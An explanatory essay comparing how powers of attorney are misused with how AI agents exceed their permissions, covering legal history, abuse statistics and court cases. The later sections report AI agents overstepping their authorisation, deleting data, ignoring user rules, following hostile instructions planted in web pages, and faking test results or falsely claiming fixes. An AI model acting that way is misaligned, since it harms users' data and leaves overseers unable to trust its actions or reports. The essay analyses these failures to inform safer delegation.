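# How powers of attorney fail in practice, and what permission schemes for AI agents can learn from them

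## How a power of attorney works and how an AI agent gets its permissions

A power of attorney is a legal document in which one person authorises another to act on their behalf, typically to run a bank account, pay bills or sell property. Many people who sign one are planning for old age or illness, and they usually choose a relative. In 2026 OpenAI and Meta began offering the public AI agents that work in a similar way. A user gives the agent continuing access to email, files, money and online accounts.

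The New York philanthropist Brooke Astor gave a power of attorney to her only son, Anthony Marshall, who managed her money in the last years of her life, when she had Alzheimer's disease. Marshall gave himself a retroactive pay rise of about $1 million. His authority over the money let him do this without forging anything, and his mother was too ill to check on him. In 2006, Marshall's own son Philip went to court to ask for a guardian to replace his father, and the dispute led to a criminal investigation. In October 2009, two years after Astor died at 105, a Manhattan jury convicted Marshall of grand larceny and other crimes.

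### The parts of the instrument

The person who grants the power is the principal, or in England and Wales the donor. The person who receives it is the attorney, usually a family member and rarely a lawyer. US law calls this person an "agent", a word now also used for a kind of software. A principal can appoint two or more co-attorneys, and the wording of the power of attorney determines whether they must act together or may each act alone.

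A power of attorney is of little use unless outsiders honour it. A bank clerk shown the document must decide whether to treat the attorney's signature as the principal's. If the clerk does, and the attorney acts within the power, the principal is bound as if she had signed herself. The same goes for the buyer of a house, the land registry that records the sale and the care home that sends the invoices.

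Some powers of attorney are limited, for instance to the sale of one flat before a certain date. A general power covers all of the principal's property and finances, except that in many US states an attorney may do certain things, such as make gifts, only if the document names them. The powers to do these things are called specific-grant powers, or "hot powers" among US lawyers. *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, a 2013 paper by Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann for the National Center for State Courts, lists the breadth of a general power among the reasons the instrument is popular, along with its low cost, its privacy and how easy it is to sign.

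The law's main limit on the attorney is fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully for another person's benefit and not one's own. Keilitz and colleagues write that in most US jurisdictions the attorney must make judgments that fit the principal's interests and values, but the law typically doesn't specify how, and the standard is not necessarily as strict as a trustee's. A principal can add a clause requiring an accounting, which is a record of what the attorney received, spent and transferred, shown to someone entitled to check it. Without such a clause, nobody in the US routinely looks at what the attorney does.

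An attorney can therefore do many things that the principal never wanted but that any bank would process. Here, "overreach" means an action outside the task the principal gave, whether or not the permissions allowed it. Marshall's pay rise is a clear example.

### Why durable powers exist

Until the second half of the twentieth century, a power of attorney ended when the principal lost mental capacity (the legal ability to make a given decision), which was when most families would have wanted to start using it. At common law, an agent could do only what the principal could have done in person, and the principal could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. A principal who lost capacity could no longer do those things in person or decide to revoke the power, so the agent's authority ended as well.

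The English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879) shows how awkward the rule was. A husband had let a tradesman know that his wife could buy on his credit. The husband became insane, his wife kept buying, and when he recovered he refused to pay. The Court of Appeal made him pay because nobody had told the tradesman about his insanity. Lord Justice Brett still reasoned that insanity of that degree had ended the wife's authority. So an outsider acting in good faith might have a remedy, but a wife or daughter who knew of the illness no longer had authority to act.

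The remaining option was for a judge to appoint someone to manage the person's affairs under the supervision of a court or public body. This appointee is called a guardian or conservator in the US and today a deputy in England and Wales. The specialists whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed considered guardianship more expensive, intrusive and cumbersome than a power of attorney.

Legislators solved the problem by creating durable powers of attorney, which stay in force after the principal loses capacity. Virginia passed an early statute in the 1950s, the Uniform Probate Code of 1969 gave other states a model, and the UK Parliament followed for England and Wales with the Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985. In England and Wales, durable powers are called enduring or, since 2007, lasting.

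The reform deliberately removed a crude protection for principals. Under the old rule, an attorney could not lawfully go on acting for a principal who was unable to object. A durable power lets the attorney continue, even though the principal, the only person who could have revoked the authority with a sentence, no longer can.

### Making a power in the US and in England and Wales

Granting a power of attorney in the US takes only a few steps. The principal fills in a form, naming an attorney and marking the powers to grant, and signs it before a notary. The form often comes from the state's own statute and is free online. No lawyer is required, and the document doesn't have to be registered, except for real estate transactions in some states. The attorney can then take it to the bank.

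The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006) is a model law from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt. Most states have enacted a version of it. The Act makes a power durable unless the document provides otherwise. It is meant to keep powers of attorney inexpensive and out of court while adding protections, including a longer list of people who may ask a judge to review an attorney's conduct.

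England and Wales require more steps before an attorney can act. The principal, who must be an adult with capacity, fills in a prescribed form. An independent person, the certificate provider, must then confirm that the principal understands the document and that nobody is putting pressure on them. The attorneys sign too. The Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, must register the power before anyone can use it, and people whom the principal has chosen to notify can object. After registration, an attorney for property and money can start at once if the principal agrees, while an attorney for health and welfare must wait until the principal cannot make the decision in question.

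The Mental Capacity Act 2005, in force since October 2007, governs decisions made for people in England and Wales who cannot make their own. It replaced the enduring power of attorney with the lasting power of attorney, and it requires attorneys to act in the principal's best interests.

The English steps check whether the principal meant to give the power, which American practice leaves largely to the notary. Both systems focus mostly on the signing, and neither routinely checks what the attorney does in the years afterwards.

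### How an AI agent comes to act

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Its permission scheme is the set of rules and software that determine what it may do, when it must ask for approval and how its access ends. Granting the agent permission, the step equivalent to signing a power of attorney before a notary, takes a minute or two.

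First the user connects an account. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT user picks an app, signs in to their account with the company that runs it, reviews the services and permissions requested, and authorises access. Some companies group related services on one screen, and OpenAI advises users to review each one before approving.

The email provider or shop then issues a token, a digital key that lets the agent into the account. The token's scope sets what the agent may do, such as read mail, or read and send it. The agent's software attaches the token to every request, and the provider's computers check it much as the bank clerk checks the document. Scopes tend to be broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, describes those in the emerging industry standards as coarse-grained.

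Next the user sets a goal, and the model works out the steps. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as searching the mailbox for invoices, opening a web page or sending a message. The model uses the result of each call to choose the next one. This has no close precedent in ordinary software, where a programmer fixes the sequence in advance. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It could process the records locally or pass them to an outside service, which would disclose their contents to another company. Either route produces the report, but permission for one doesn't necessarily cover the other, so a finished report doesn't prove that the assistant stayed within its authority.

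Before a tool call takes effect, the permission scheme allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Standing rules, which are permissions set in advance (allow, ask or never), decide most cases. If the rule is "ask", the user gets an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that one action. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a scheduled task in ChatGPT that needs approval pauses until the user has reviewed the action.

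The access a provider grants and ChatGPT's own settings are separate controls, but users can easily take them for one. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the settings control how ChatGPT uses an app once access exists and do not change the access the provider has granted. Suppose a token allows sending mail and the user has told ChatGPT never to send any. The email provider would still accept a message, so only OpenAI's software prevents ChatGPT from sending one. Similarly, a private instruction to an attorney ("don't touch the savings") restrains the attorney, but the bank doesn't know about it.

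### Two agents on sale in 2026

Muse, which Meta launched in the US in September 2026, illustrates most of these parts. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own cloud computer with its own browser and keeps working after the user closes the app. The user decides which apps to connect and how much access to allow, such as whether Muse may only read email or may also send it. Passwords and card details are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. For purchases, a payment service can generate a single-use card number.

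A second program, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine as Muse and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Muse asks for the user's consent before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, keeps what Meta calls a "complete audit trail", and lets users change access or disconnect a service at any time.

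As described, this delegation has better safeguards than most powers of attorney. The grant is narrow, the Sentinel checks the agent's actions, records are automatic, and permission can be revoked instantly. Astor's family had to go to court to get less protection than this. But the description comes from the manufacturer at launch, and it gives no figures on how often the Sentinel misses something or how carefully people read the prompts. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which is why Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them.

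OpenAI's equivalent is the dot. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes it as a proactive assistant with its own computer that makes progress between conversations. The user chooses what it can do alone and can pause it at any time. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that US subscribers to the Pro plan could let a dot shop with a payment token in place of their card details, but still had to review the items and total, choose the card and confirm with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects to loosen these requirements over time.

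None of these products is an agent in the legal sense, because an AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot owe a fiduciary duty, and no court can fine or imprison it, so if it exceeds its authority, the loss has to fall on the user, the company behind the software or the outsider who dealt with it. Lawyers dispute how far the law of agency should apply to such systems, but a comparison with powers of attorney does not depend on the answer, because it concerns how delegation works: who sets the limits, who monitors the agent, who keeps the record, who honours the authority and how that authority ends.

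### An agent that runs a household

Ellen, a hypothetical retired teacher, has always done the paperwork for herself and her husband and is tired of it. She sets up an agent like Muse or dot, lets it read and send email from her account, and connects her electricity, internet and insurance accounts and a payment card. Her standing rules allow the agent to read and sort all mail, answer companies she already deals with, and pay regular bills. It must ask before it buys anything or writes to a stranger, and it must never touch the savings account. She tells it to keep on top of the bills and stop the household from overpaying.

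This is close to what the makers advertise. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes a dot that notices an unexpected increase in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, the dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves.

If Ellen's internet bill goes up, the agent could write to complain, look for a rival company and ask her about switching, or accept the discount that her current company emails to customers who sign up for another two years. Under her rules, accepting the discount counts as a reply to a company she already deals with, so the agent can do it without asking her. Her bill would fall, as she wanted, but she would also have a two-year contract that she was never asked about.

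Some years later Ellen develops dementia. At common law an attorney's authority would have ended when she lost capacity. Her agent's tokens stay valid until they expire or somebody presses "disconnect", regardless of her state of mind. The agent keeps paying, replying and renewing under rules she can no longer review. Her daughter holds a durable power of attorney and has shown it to the bank, but she may not know the agent exists.

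## How often delegated authority is misused, and how far the figures can be trusted

Nobody knows how often attorneys misuse their powers. Calculating a rate requires the number of cases of misuse and the number of powers in use. Neither is known in the US, where most powers of attorney are never registered.

Even the broader problem of financial abuse is hard to count. *Financial Abuse of the Elderly in Domestic Settings* (Hafemeister, 2003) gives four reasons: the US had no national system for recording it, many cases go unreported, definitions vary, and abuse is difficult to detect. Some states counted only deliberate misuse of an older person's money, while others included carelessness. Some also required the perpetrator to have gained something, which leaves out an attorney who only wastes the money. Hafemeister added that even experienced professionals struggle to tell an unwise transaction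 from an exploitative one, and that an arrangement can start out as help and turn into theft as the older person's mind declines.

Existing statistics rarely count misuse of powers of attorney separately. Using a power beyond its purpose is one of fifteen entries in Hafemeister's list of financial abuses, along with forged signatures, misused bank cards and overcharging for care. Helplines in two Australian states also count it under financial abuse, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Powers of attorney and financial abuse of older people in Australia* (2020). Writers on the subject therefore tend to borrow figures from the wider category. WISER/NAPSA's *Senior Financial Abuse* (2016), a fact sheet on power-of-attorney abuse from two American non-profit groups, opens with an estimated annual loss of about $2.9 billion from all financial abuse of older Americans.

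Many victims can't report the abuse because they don't know about it. "Mrs F", whose case appears in Fetters' *Financial Exploitation Data Book* (2014), a review of investigations in Oregon, moved into assisted living in 2010 and gave her grandson power of attorney. Her memory then declined until she no longer knew who had her chequebook. The grandson sold her house for $200,000, spent about half on her care and other needs, and kept the rest. Mrs F never complained. The facility became worried when a payment bounced, and an official noticed the house sale when the grandson then applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to cover her fees. In Oregon in 2013, victims reported only 5.7% of substantiated financial exploitation cases, compared with 11.3% of substantiated physical abuse cases. Fetters suggests that some victims stayed silent because they felt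 ashamed or wanted to protect the perpetrator, and others because they had no idea anything was wrong.

### The Public Guardian's figures for England and Wales

Registration is compulsory in England and Wales, so the number of powers is known there. According to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), the register held 10,620,245 lasting and enduring powers at the end of the year. People raised 13,183 concerns with the agency that year. It accepted 3,645 for investigation and referred the other 9,538 to other services.

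The agency also closed 2,982 investigations. Of these, 13% led to action in the Court of Protection, which can remove an attorney. Another 5% ended in a milder measure, such as asking the attorney for a revised account in a few months. The remaining 82% needed no further action.

That works out at about 12 concerns and 3.4 accepted cases for every 10,000 registered powers. Court action followed in roughly 390 cases, or one for every 27,000 powers. These figures count concerns raised and the action taken on them. They would suggest that signing a power of attorney is very safe only if they also measured how often abuse occurs.

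The size of the register makes the rates look too low, though. Many people sign years before they need help, and the attorney may do nothing until then. In 2025–26 alone the agency received 1,589,500 applications, equal to 15% of the register, and many of those principals can presumably still run their own affairs. If one registered power in five were in use, the rate would rise from 12 concerns per 10,000 registered powers to 62 per 10,000 in use. A principal can also register one power for money and another for health, so there are fewer principals than powers. The rates also cover only one year, while a power may be in use for ten. At 12 concerns per 10,000 a year, about 1.2% of powers would attract a concern over a decade, assuming none attracted two.

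The count misses some abuse because the agency investigates on behalf of people who lack mental capacity, and its oversight ends when the principal dies. If children discover after a parent's death that their brother emptied the parent's account, they have to take their complaint elsewhere, and the case isn't counted.

Other features of the count push it up. It includes complaints about court-appointed deputies, who held 64,456 deputyships at the end of the year. Including these complaints probably makes little difference. If 1,000 of the concerns were about deputies, the rate for powers of attorney would fall only from 12.4 to 11.5 per 10,000. Mistaken complaints may matter more. Relatives argue over money, and a sister who sees large withdrawals may not know that they paid for a new roof.

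The 82% of investigations that needed no further action include cases where the agency found no evidence for the concern and cases where the investigation itself solved the problem, so not all of them were false alarms. In one of the agency's examples, a principal's care home had served an eviction notice over unpaid fees. The attorneys had stolen nothing, but they were overwhelmed and hadn't decided whether to sell the principal's house. With help from the agency and the local council, they arranged to defer the payments, and the home withdrew the notice. The agency recorded the case as needing no further action, although the principal had nearly been evicted because of the attorneys' indecision.

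The agency's procedures also affect the figures, even if attorneys behave no differently. Concerns rose by 17% from the year before, yet accepted cases fell by 5%, which the agency attributes to stricter screening and a focus on large, complex investigations. When care home fees go unpaid, it now asks the attorneys to act before it considers a full investigation. In October 2025 it launched an online form that makes complaining easier. The agency has also revised past figures. It first reported 3,465 closed investigations for 2024–25, then cut the figure to 2,959 after cleaning up its records, so the outcome percentages it had published were also wrong.

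Two American estimates give an idea of how far unreported cases could raise the rate. Hafemeister cites a national study from the 1990s that put unreported elder abuse and neglect at about five incidents for every one reported. Fetters cites a New York study that put the ratio for financial exploitation at 44 to one. If every case accepted by the Office of the Public Guardian involved real abuse, and one of these ratios held in England and Wales, the true rate would be about 21 per 10,000 powers of attorney on the lower ratio and 154 on the higher. Both assumptions are shaky and the two results differ sevenfold, so we can't tell from the official figures whether abuse is rare.

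### Surveys of older people

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by asking a random sample of older people what has happened to them. Peterson, Burnes, Caccamise and colleagues (2014), in *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, did this with 4,156 people aged 60 and over living in the community in New York State. They found that 2.7% had been financially exploited in the past year and 4.7% at some point in their lives.

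The researchers asked about five things: stolen or misappropriated money or property, coercion into giving up rights or property, impersonation to obtain property or services, housemates who didn't pay their share, and relatives or friends who left the person destitute. Theft by an attorney would presumably fall under the first, along with every other kind of theft.

The Australian survey was larger but had a lower response rate, 15.5%. For the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study*, interviewers rang random telephone numbers in early 2020 and spoke to 7,000 people aged 65 and over. According to *Elder abuse in Australia* (2022), the institute's summary of the results on financial abuse, 2% of people reported such abuse in the previous twelve months. The most common kind was pressure to give or lend money or property, which affected 42% of victims.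 The item closest to misuse of a power of attorney was someone making financial decisions for the victim without permission, which 7% of victims reported. That is only about ten people in the sample, and whoever made the decisions may not have held a power of attorney.

Only the British survey names power of attorney in its definition of financial abuse, which covers "theft, fraud, misuse of power of attorney" and the like. NatCen and King's College London's *UK Study of Abuse and Neglect of Older People* (2007) is based on home interviews with 2,111 people aged 66 and over, with a response rate of 65%. It found that 0.7% had suffered financial abuse by relatives, close friends or care workers in the past year. That is about 15 people, too few to break down by method, and the study didn't publish a breakdown. A literature review for the charity Help the Aged, summarised in the Money and Pensions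 Service's *The extent and nature of financial abuse among older people*, put the figure at 1.2% for abuse by anyone the person knew.

*Elder Abuse*, a policy paper from AARP, the American organisation for older people, cites a survey funded by the National Institute of Justice in which 11% of US adults aged 60 and over had experienced some form of abuse in the past year. This figure does not measure financial abuse, so it does not show how often people misuse powers of attorney.

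The surveys don't establish what share of financial abuse involves powers of attorney, and they disagree on how common such abuse is. The Australian Institute of Family Studies quotes a pooled estimate of 6.8%, which Yon and colleagues calculated in 2017 from 52 studies in 28 countries. This is almost ten times the British figure. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between countries, but the surveys also covered different acts, perpetrators and age groups.

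The New York, Australian and British surveys all left out people whose mental state made an interview impossible, the same people durable powers are meant to serve. The British and Australian researchers therefore expected their figures to be too low, and Action on Elder Abuse, a British charity, made the same criticism of the 0.7% figure in 2007, according to *Financial Abuse of People lacking mental capacity* (2017).

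It is hard to say how much too low the figures are. The Australian Institute of Family Studies describes a second pooled analysis, by Ho and colleagues, in which about 10% of older people reported abuse of some kind. When the information came from carers, nurses, doctors and other third parties, the figure was 34%. The third-party studies included people with dementia and residents of care homes, but they drew on particular groups of informants rather than random samples, so the 34% can't simply replace the 10%. The New York results also suggest that the figures are too low, because people there who needed help with at least one everyday task, such as shopping or handling money, were about 1.7 times as likely to have been exploited in the past year as those who needed none.

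One Australian result seems to favour powers of attorney. In a second summary with the same main title, on wills and powers of attorney, the Australian Institute of Family Studies reports that 52% of people surveyed had granted an enduring power. Among those whose power was active, meaning the attorney could use it when needed, 13% had experienced some kind of abuse, compared with 17% of people without an enduring power.

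The lower rate of abuse among Australians who had granted a power of attorney isn't good evidence that these powers protect people. Poorer Australians were less likely to have granted one and more likely to suffer financial abuse, which could explain the difference even if the powers had no effect. Similarly, 14% of people with a will reported abuse, compared with 20% of people without one, though a will can't stop a relative from stealing while its author is alive. The interviewers also couldn't include people too ill to answer, whose attorneys would have taken over completely.

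### The share in adult protective services cases

The best available clue to the attorneys' share comes from the Oregon review that described Mrs F. Oregon's adult protective services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse of older and disabled adults, handled 2,929 reports of financial exploitation in 2013. Fetters drew on 623 of these that staff had read individually. In substantiated cases, 33% of perpetrators had a fiduciary relationship with the victim, up from 25% in a similar review of 2011 cases.

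Fetters counts guardians, conservators, trustees, executors and people who collect government benefits for someone else as fiduciaries, along with attorneys. Attorneys therefore made up at most a third of the perpetrators, and the data come from one state more than a decade ago. Relatives accounted for 85% of substantiated cases involving fiduciaries, compared with 46% of all substantiated cases, which fits the usual picture of an attorney as a son, daughter or grandchild.

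Investigators also substantiated a larger share of allegations when they had bank statements, receipts or similar records. They had such records in a third of the sampled cases and substantiated 47% of the allegations in those cases, against 30% across the whole sample. The stronger cases may also have had better paperwork, but Fetters judged that in 14% of the cases without records, having them would probably have changed the outcome.

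Multiplying Oregon's third by New York's 2.7% would not give a reliable estimate of the share of older people whom fiduciaries exploit each year, because the two figures describe different populations. Oregon's cases include people with advanced dementia, whom the New York researchers left out. Even a correct estimate of that share would not give the risk of signing a power of attorney. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many people in Oregon had signed one.

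### How often AI agents overreach

Misuse by AI agents should be easier to count, because a developer can log every tool call and knows how many tasks its agents have run, whereas no public agency knows how many cheques attorneys wrote last year. But most rates published so far come from tests rather than real use.

In October 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* reported that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. The researchers judged this separately from whether the agent finished the task, since an agent can do either without the other. The model GLM 5.3 completed almost every task, but in one configuration it both completed the task and exceeded its authority in 24.8% of runs. Longer reasoning did not significantly change the overall rate. Agents also overstepped about as often when no direct harm to safety or privacy would follow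 as when it would, so counting only harmful incidents would miss many cases.

The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. This is true only if the user's tasks resemble the test tasks, which the researchers selected to study this problem. Most of what an agent does for someone like Ellen, such as filing a receipt or paying the usual water bill, gives it little opportunity to exceed its authorisation.

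A small change to a test can also produce very different rates for the same product. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs on harmless programming tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the instructions included a sentence stating what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when that sentence was left out.

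Definitions are as much of a problem for figures on AI agents as they are in American elder abuse law. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) separates two errors an agent can make when asked to delete something: deleting the wrong item, and using a broader or more destructive command than the job requires, even on the right item. Its "overstep rate" counts both, so a benchmark that checked only for wrong deletions would give a lower rate for the same behaviour.

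The closest thing to a rate from real work comes from OpenAI, which monitors its own staff's coding agents. The monitoring system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's report on the company's March 2026 disclosure. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them because employees were trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

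If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is one alert per 20,000 runs. At the benchmark's rate of 19.2%, those runs would have included 3,840 cases of overreach. Much of this gap must come from differences in what each group counted. OpenAI was looking for signs of serious misconduct, and an agent that tidied up one more file than it should have might not have set off an alert. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they hadn't. That is reassuring, but it could still have missed cases that employees missed too. OpenAI's programmers are also better placed to notice a strange action than most people who give an agent access to their email.

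The benchmark figure can't be treated as an upper limit either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's description of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When staff used it in a limited, monitored way, they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's usual evaluations had not captured. An agent that works alone for days may overstep its authority in ways nobody thought to test for.

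A count of incidents doesn't show how often agents misuse their authority unless we also know how much work they did. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Jungco (2026), in *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests*, reported only 19 actions, though they included deception and attempts to plant malicious code. Nineteen would be a lot in 100 runs but very few in a million, and tens of thousands could be a small fraction of all the work that agents do.

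AI agents have caused damage outside the laboratory. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the live database and a backup at a company called PocketOS in 2026.

The rates for attorneys and AI agents would not be directly comparable even if the counts were perfect, because one is per power per year and the other is per task. Suppose Ellen's agent handles 20 tasks a day and oversteps in one task out of 10,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one overreach in a year of 7,300 tasks is 1 − 0.9999^7,300, or about 52%. At the benchmark's rate of 19.2%, she would have nearly four a day. Most would probably be minor, like the two-year internet contract, and few people would report an attorney to the Public Guardian for that. An agent also has no bank account of its own, so its overreach is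 less likely to resemble the theft from Mrs F.

To get a trustworthy rate, researchers would have to pick delegations at random and check what the attorney or agent did, whether or not anyone had complained. For powers of attorney, this would mean reading the bank statements of thousands of families, and in many of them the principal can no longer consent. Developers of AI agents could do it far more easily. Anthropic has already analysed how some 235,000 people used Claude Code in about 400,000 sessions, with a method meant to preserve their privacy. A similar analysis could estimate how often the agent acted outside the task, although someone would still have to judge what each user had meant to allow.

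## Why attorneys and AI agents exceed their authority

A son who thinks of his mother's savings as his own needs a different safeguard from a daughter who never understood the form she signed. Likewise, an AI agent that misreads a request has a different problem from one that follows a message that a thief planted. Figures on how often attorneys and agents overstep don't separate these cases. The best evidence on why they overstep comes from judges who hear attorneys explain what they did and, for AI agents, mostly from users who complained in public.

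### What attorneys told the Court of Protection

In *Exploring Financial Abuse as a Feature of Family Life*, Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues examined 34 Court of Protection judgments from 2015 about how someone had used, or might use, authority over another person's property and money. Most were about attorneys, and some were about deputies. The sample came from the 63 cases from 1 January to 9 November that appeared on BAILII, a free website of court decisions. The researchers excluded 14 cases about deprivation of liberty and 13 about medical treatment, and overlooked two.

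The typical principal was an old woman with dementia. Of the 34 principals, 74% were women, 79% were aged 70 or over, and 21 lived in care homes. The Public Guardian brought 18 of the cases, usually after an investigation, and relatives brought 13.

The researchers found signs of financial misbehaviour in 18 cases and family disputes in 23, with both present in 14. In at least 12 cases the attorney had failed to keep or produce accounts. Attorneys have only a narrow power to make gifts, but at least 10 cases involved improper gifts or allegations of them, often to the attorney's own household. In *Re OL*, two sisters sold their mother's home for £730,000, then paid off one sister's mortgage and spent £80,000 on building work at the other's property.

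Unpaid care home fees were a useful warning sign. Ten of the 21 principals in care homes had fees in arrears, and the researchers saw evidence of financial abuse in eight of those ten cases. Senior Judge Denzil Lush, who heard 32 of the 34 cases, remarked in several judgments that unpaid fees tended to accompany more serious irregularities.

Dalley and colleagues studied whether difficult family relationships put vulnerable people at risk, and concluded that relatives pose a greater risk than people generally assume. Their figures only weakly support a link between quarrels and misbehaviour. Of the 34 cases, 14 showed both, and about 12 would be expected to if the two were unrelated. Quarrels also make cases more likely to reach court. A sister who trusts her brother is unlikely to ask for the bank statements, so attorneys from harmonious families may be under-represented among those who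 are caught.

Reported court cases are an unrepresentative sample in other ways too. Lush dealt with 313 safeguarding applications from the Public Guardian in 2014, so 34 published judgments from most of the following year can cover only a small part of the court's work. Few attorneys ever come before a judge. And because one judge heard nearly all the cases, the study largely reflects his view of attorneys.

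### Entitlement, ignorance, muddle and pressure

The judgments are still useful because they record explanations. Some attorneys believed the money was already theirs. In *Re SF*, a son charged his mother £400 a day for visiting her and acting as her attorney, a charge Lush called "repugnant". According to the Public Guardian's investigator, he also paid himself more than £49,000 for time spent pursuing her claim against a Welsh health board. He claimed £117,289 in expenses while her care home fees were £29,000 in arrears. He told the court that he was the sole heir, so the estate's financial interests were "effectively mine".

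The same research team's longer report, *Financial Abuse of People lacking mental capacity*, lists the ways relatives justify such behaviour to themselves. They feel entitled as family members or unpaid carers. Some reason that they will inherit the money anyway and need it more now, or that care fees and inheritance tax will otherwise reduce it.

Other attorneys didn't know what the job involved. In *Re AMH*, Lush asked an attorney called Audrey some basic questions about her duties and concluded that "she didn't have a clue". The answers were in a part of the form that she had signed. He was more worried that she didn't want to learn them.

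*Re SM* shows how muddle and self-interest can overlap. A woman with serious health problems and her son were joint attorneys for her mother. The woman mixed her mother's money with her own, let unpaid care home fees build up, failed to account to the Public Guardian, and spent her mother's money on herself, her husband and her sons. She told the court that she loved her mother and that the problems came from grief, confusion and mix-ups. Lush revoked the power. He also criticised the grandson, who as co-attorney should have helped make sure the money was managed properly.

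Personal pressure rarely worked as an excuse. The attorney in *Re GW* had a full-time job and five children, two of them with special needs. Lush accepted that the attorney was short of time and under stress, but said these were reasons to give up the role rather than carry on doing it badly.

Dalley and colleagues do not count how many cases belong under each cause, which would have been difficult. The woman in *Re SM* may have been both confused and glad of the money. Attorneys also explain themselves when they are about to lose their position, so they have a reason to claim ignorance rather than admit greed. One attorney had put his mother's money in an account under his own name and said he had thought it was enough to add the name of a property to the account title. "I simply don't believe it," Lush wrote. The judgments therefore show more reliably what excuses attorneys offer than how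 common each motive is.

The distinction still matters for prevention. The researchers recommended that the Office of the Public Guardian do more to make sure new attorneys understand their duties. That might have helped the woman in *Re SM*, but the son in *Re SF* would probably have charged his mother anyway, and Audrey already had the information.

### What went wrong in 290 reports about AI agents

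For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to this collection of cases is *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. These agents write and test software on the user's computer, where they can usually open, change and delete whatever the user can. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for a setting in which the agent never asks permission.

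The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers took 205 of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 products. Claude Code has the most, with 97, followed by OpenAI's Codex with 61. These counts are not adjusted for how much each product is used, so they don't show which products are more dangerous.

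Zhong and colleagues sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to work out their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its work and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes. These are the ones they attributed to the language model itself:

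| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleting files that the user wanted to archive |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Searching the user's whole home directory for a file in one project |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 27 | Wiping a drive because of badly placed quotation marks |
| Instructions not followed | 56 | Acknowledging a rule, then ignoring it |
| Hostile instructions in content | 21 | Leaking secrets after reading a web page |

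The categories overlap, so the rows add up to 230 even though the model was a cause in only 168 reports. For example, if a user tells an agent to delete only the files it created and the agent deletes the whole project, it has arguably both got the scope wrong and failed to follow an instruction.

Agents failed to follow instructions in two main ways. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction. In 28, the software had condensed the record of a long session to save space, and the instruction was lost from the text the model was working from. A more capable model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that was missing from its text. By contrast, an attorney who forgets the terms of a power of attorney can reread the document.

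Flaws in the surrounding software, including its controls, contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, more than the model did. That comparison may overstate the role of controls, because 83 of the reports were of weaknesses, and people who look for weaknesses often look at the controls. The user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

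Among the 207 incidents and exploits, the reports with enough detail show what happened afterwards. In 68% of these cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the damage and apologised. In 11% it gave the user false information, for example by claiming to have fixed faults that were still there or by producing fake test results.

Recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the remaining 40%, the user permanently lost some or all of the data. The researchers' remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Recovering every file does not make a leaked password secret again.

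Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% were still unaware when a security researcher reported the problem. These figures probably make agents' mistakes look easier to spot than they are, because users who never notice a missing file don't complain about it on GitHub, and programmers are more likely than most people to know what should be in a folder.

### Greed and error

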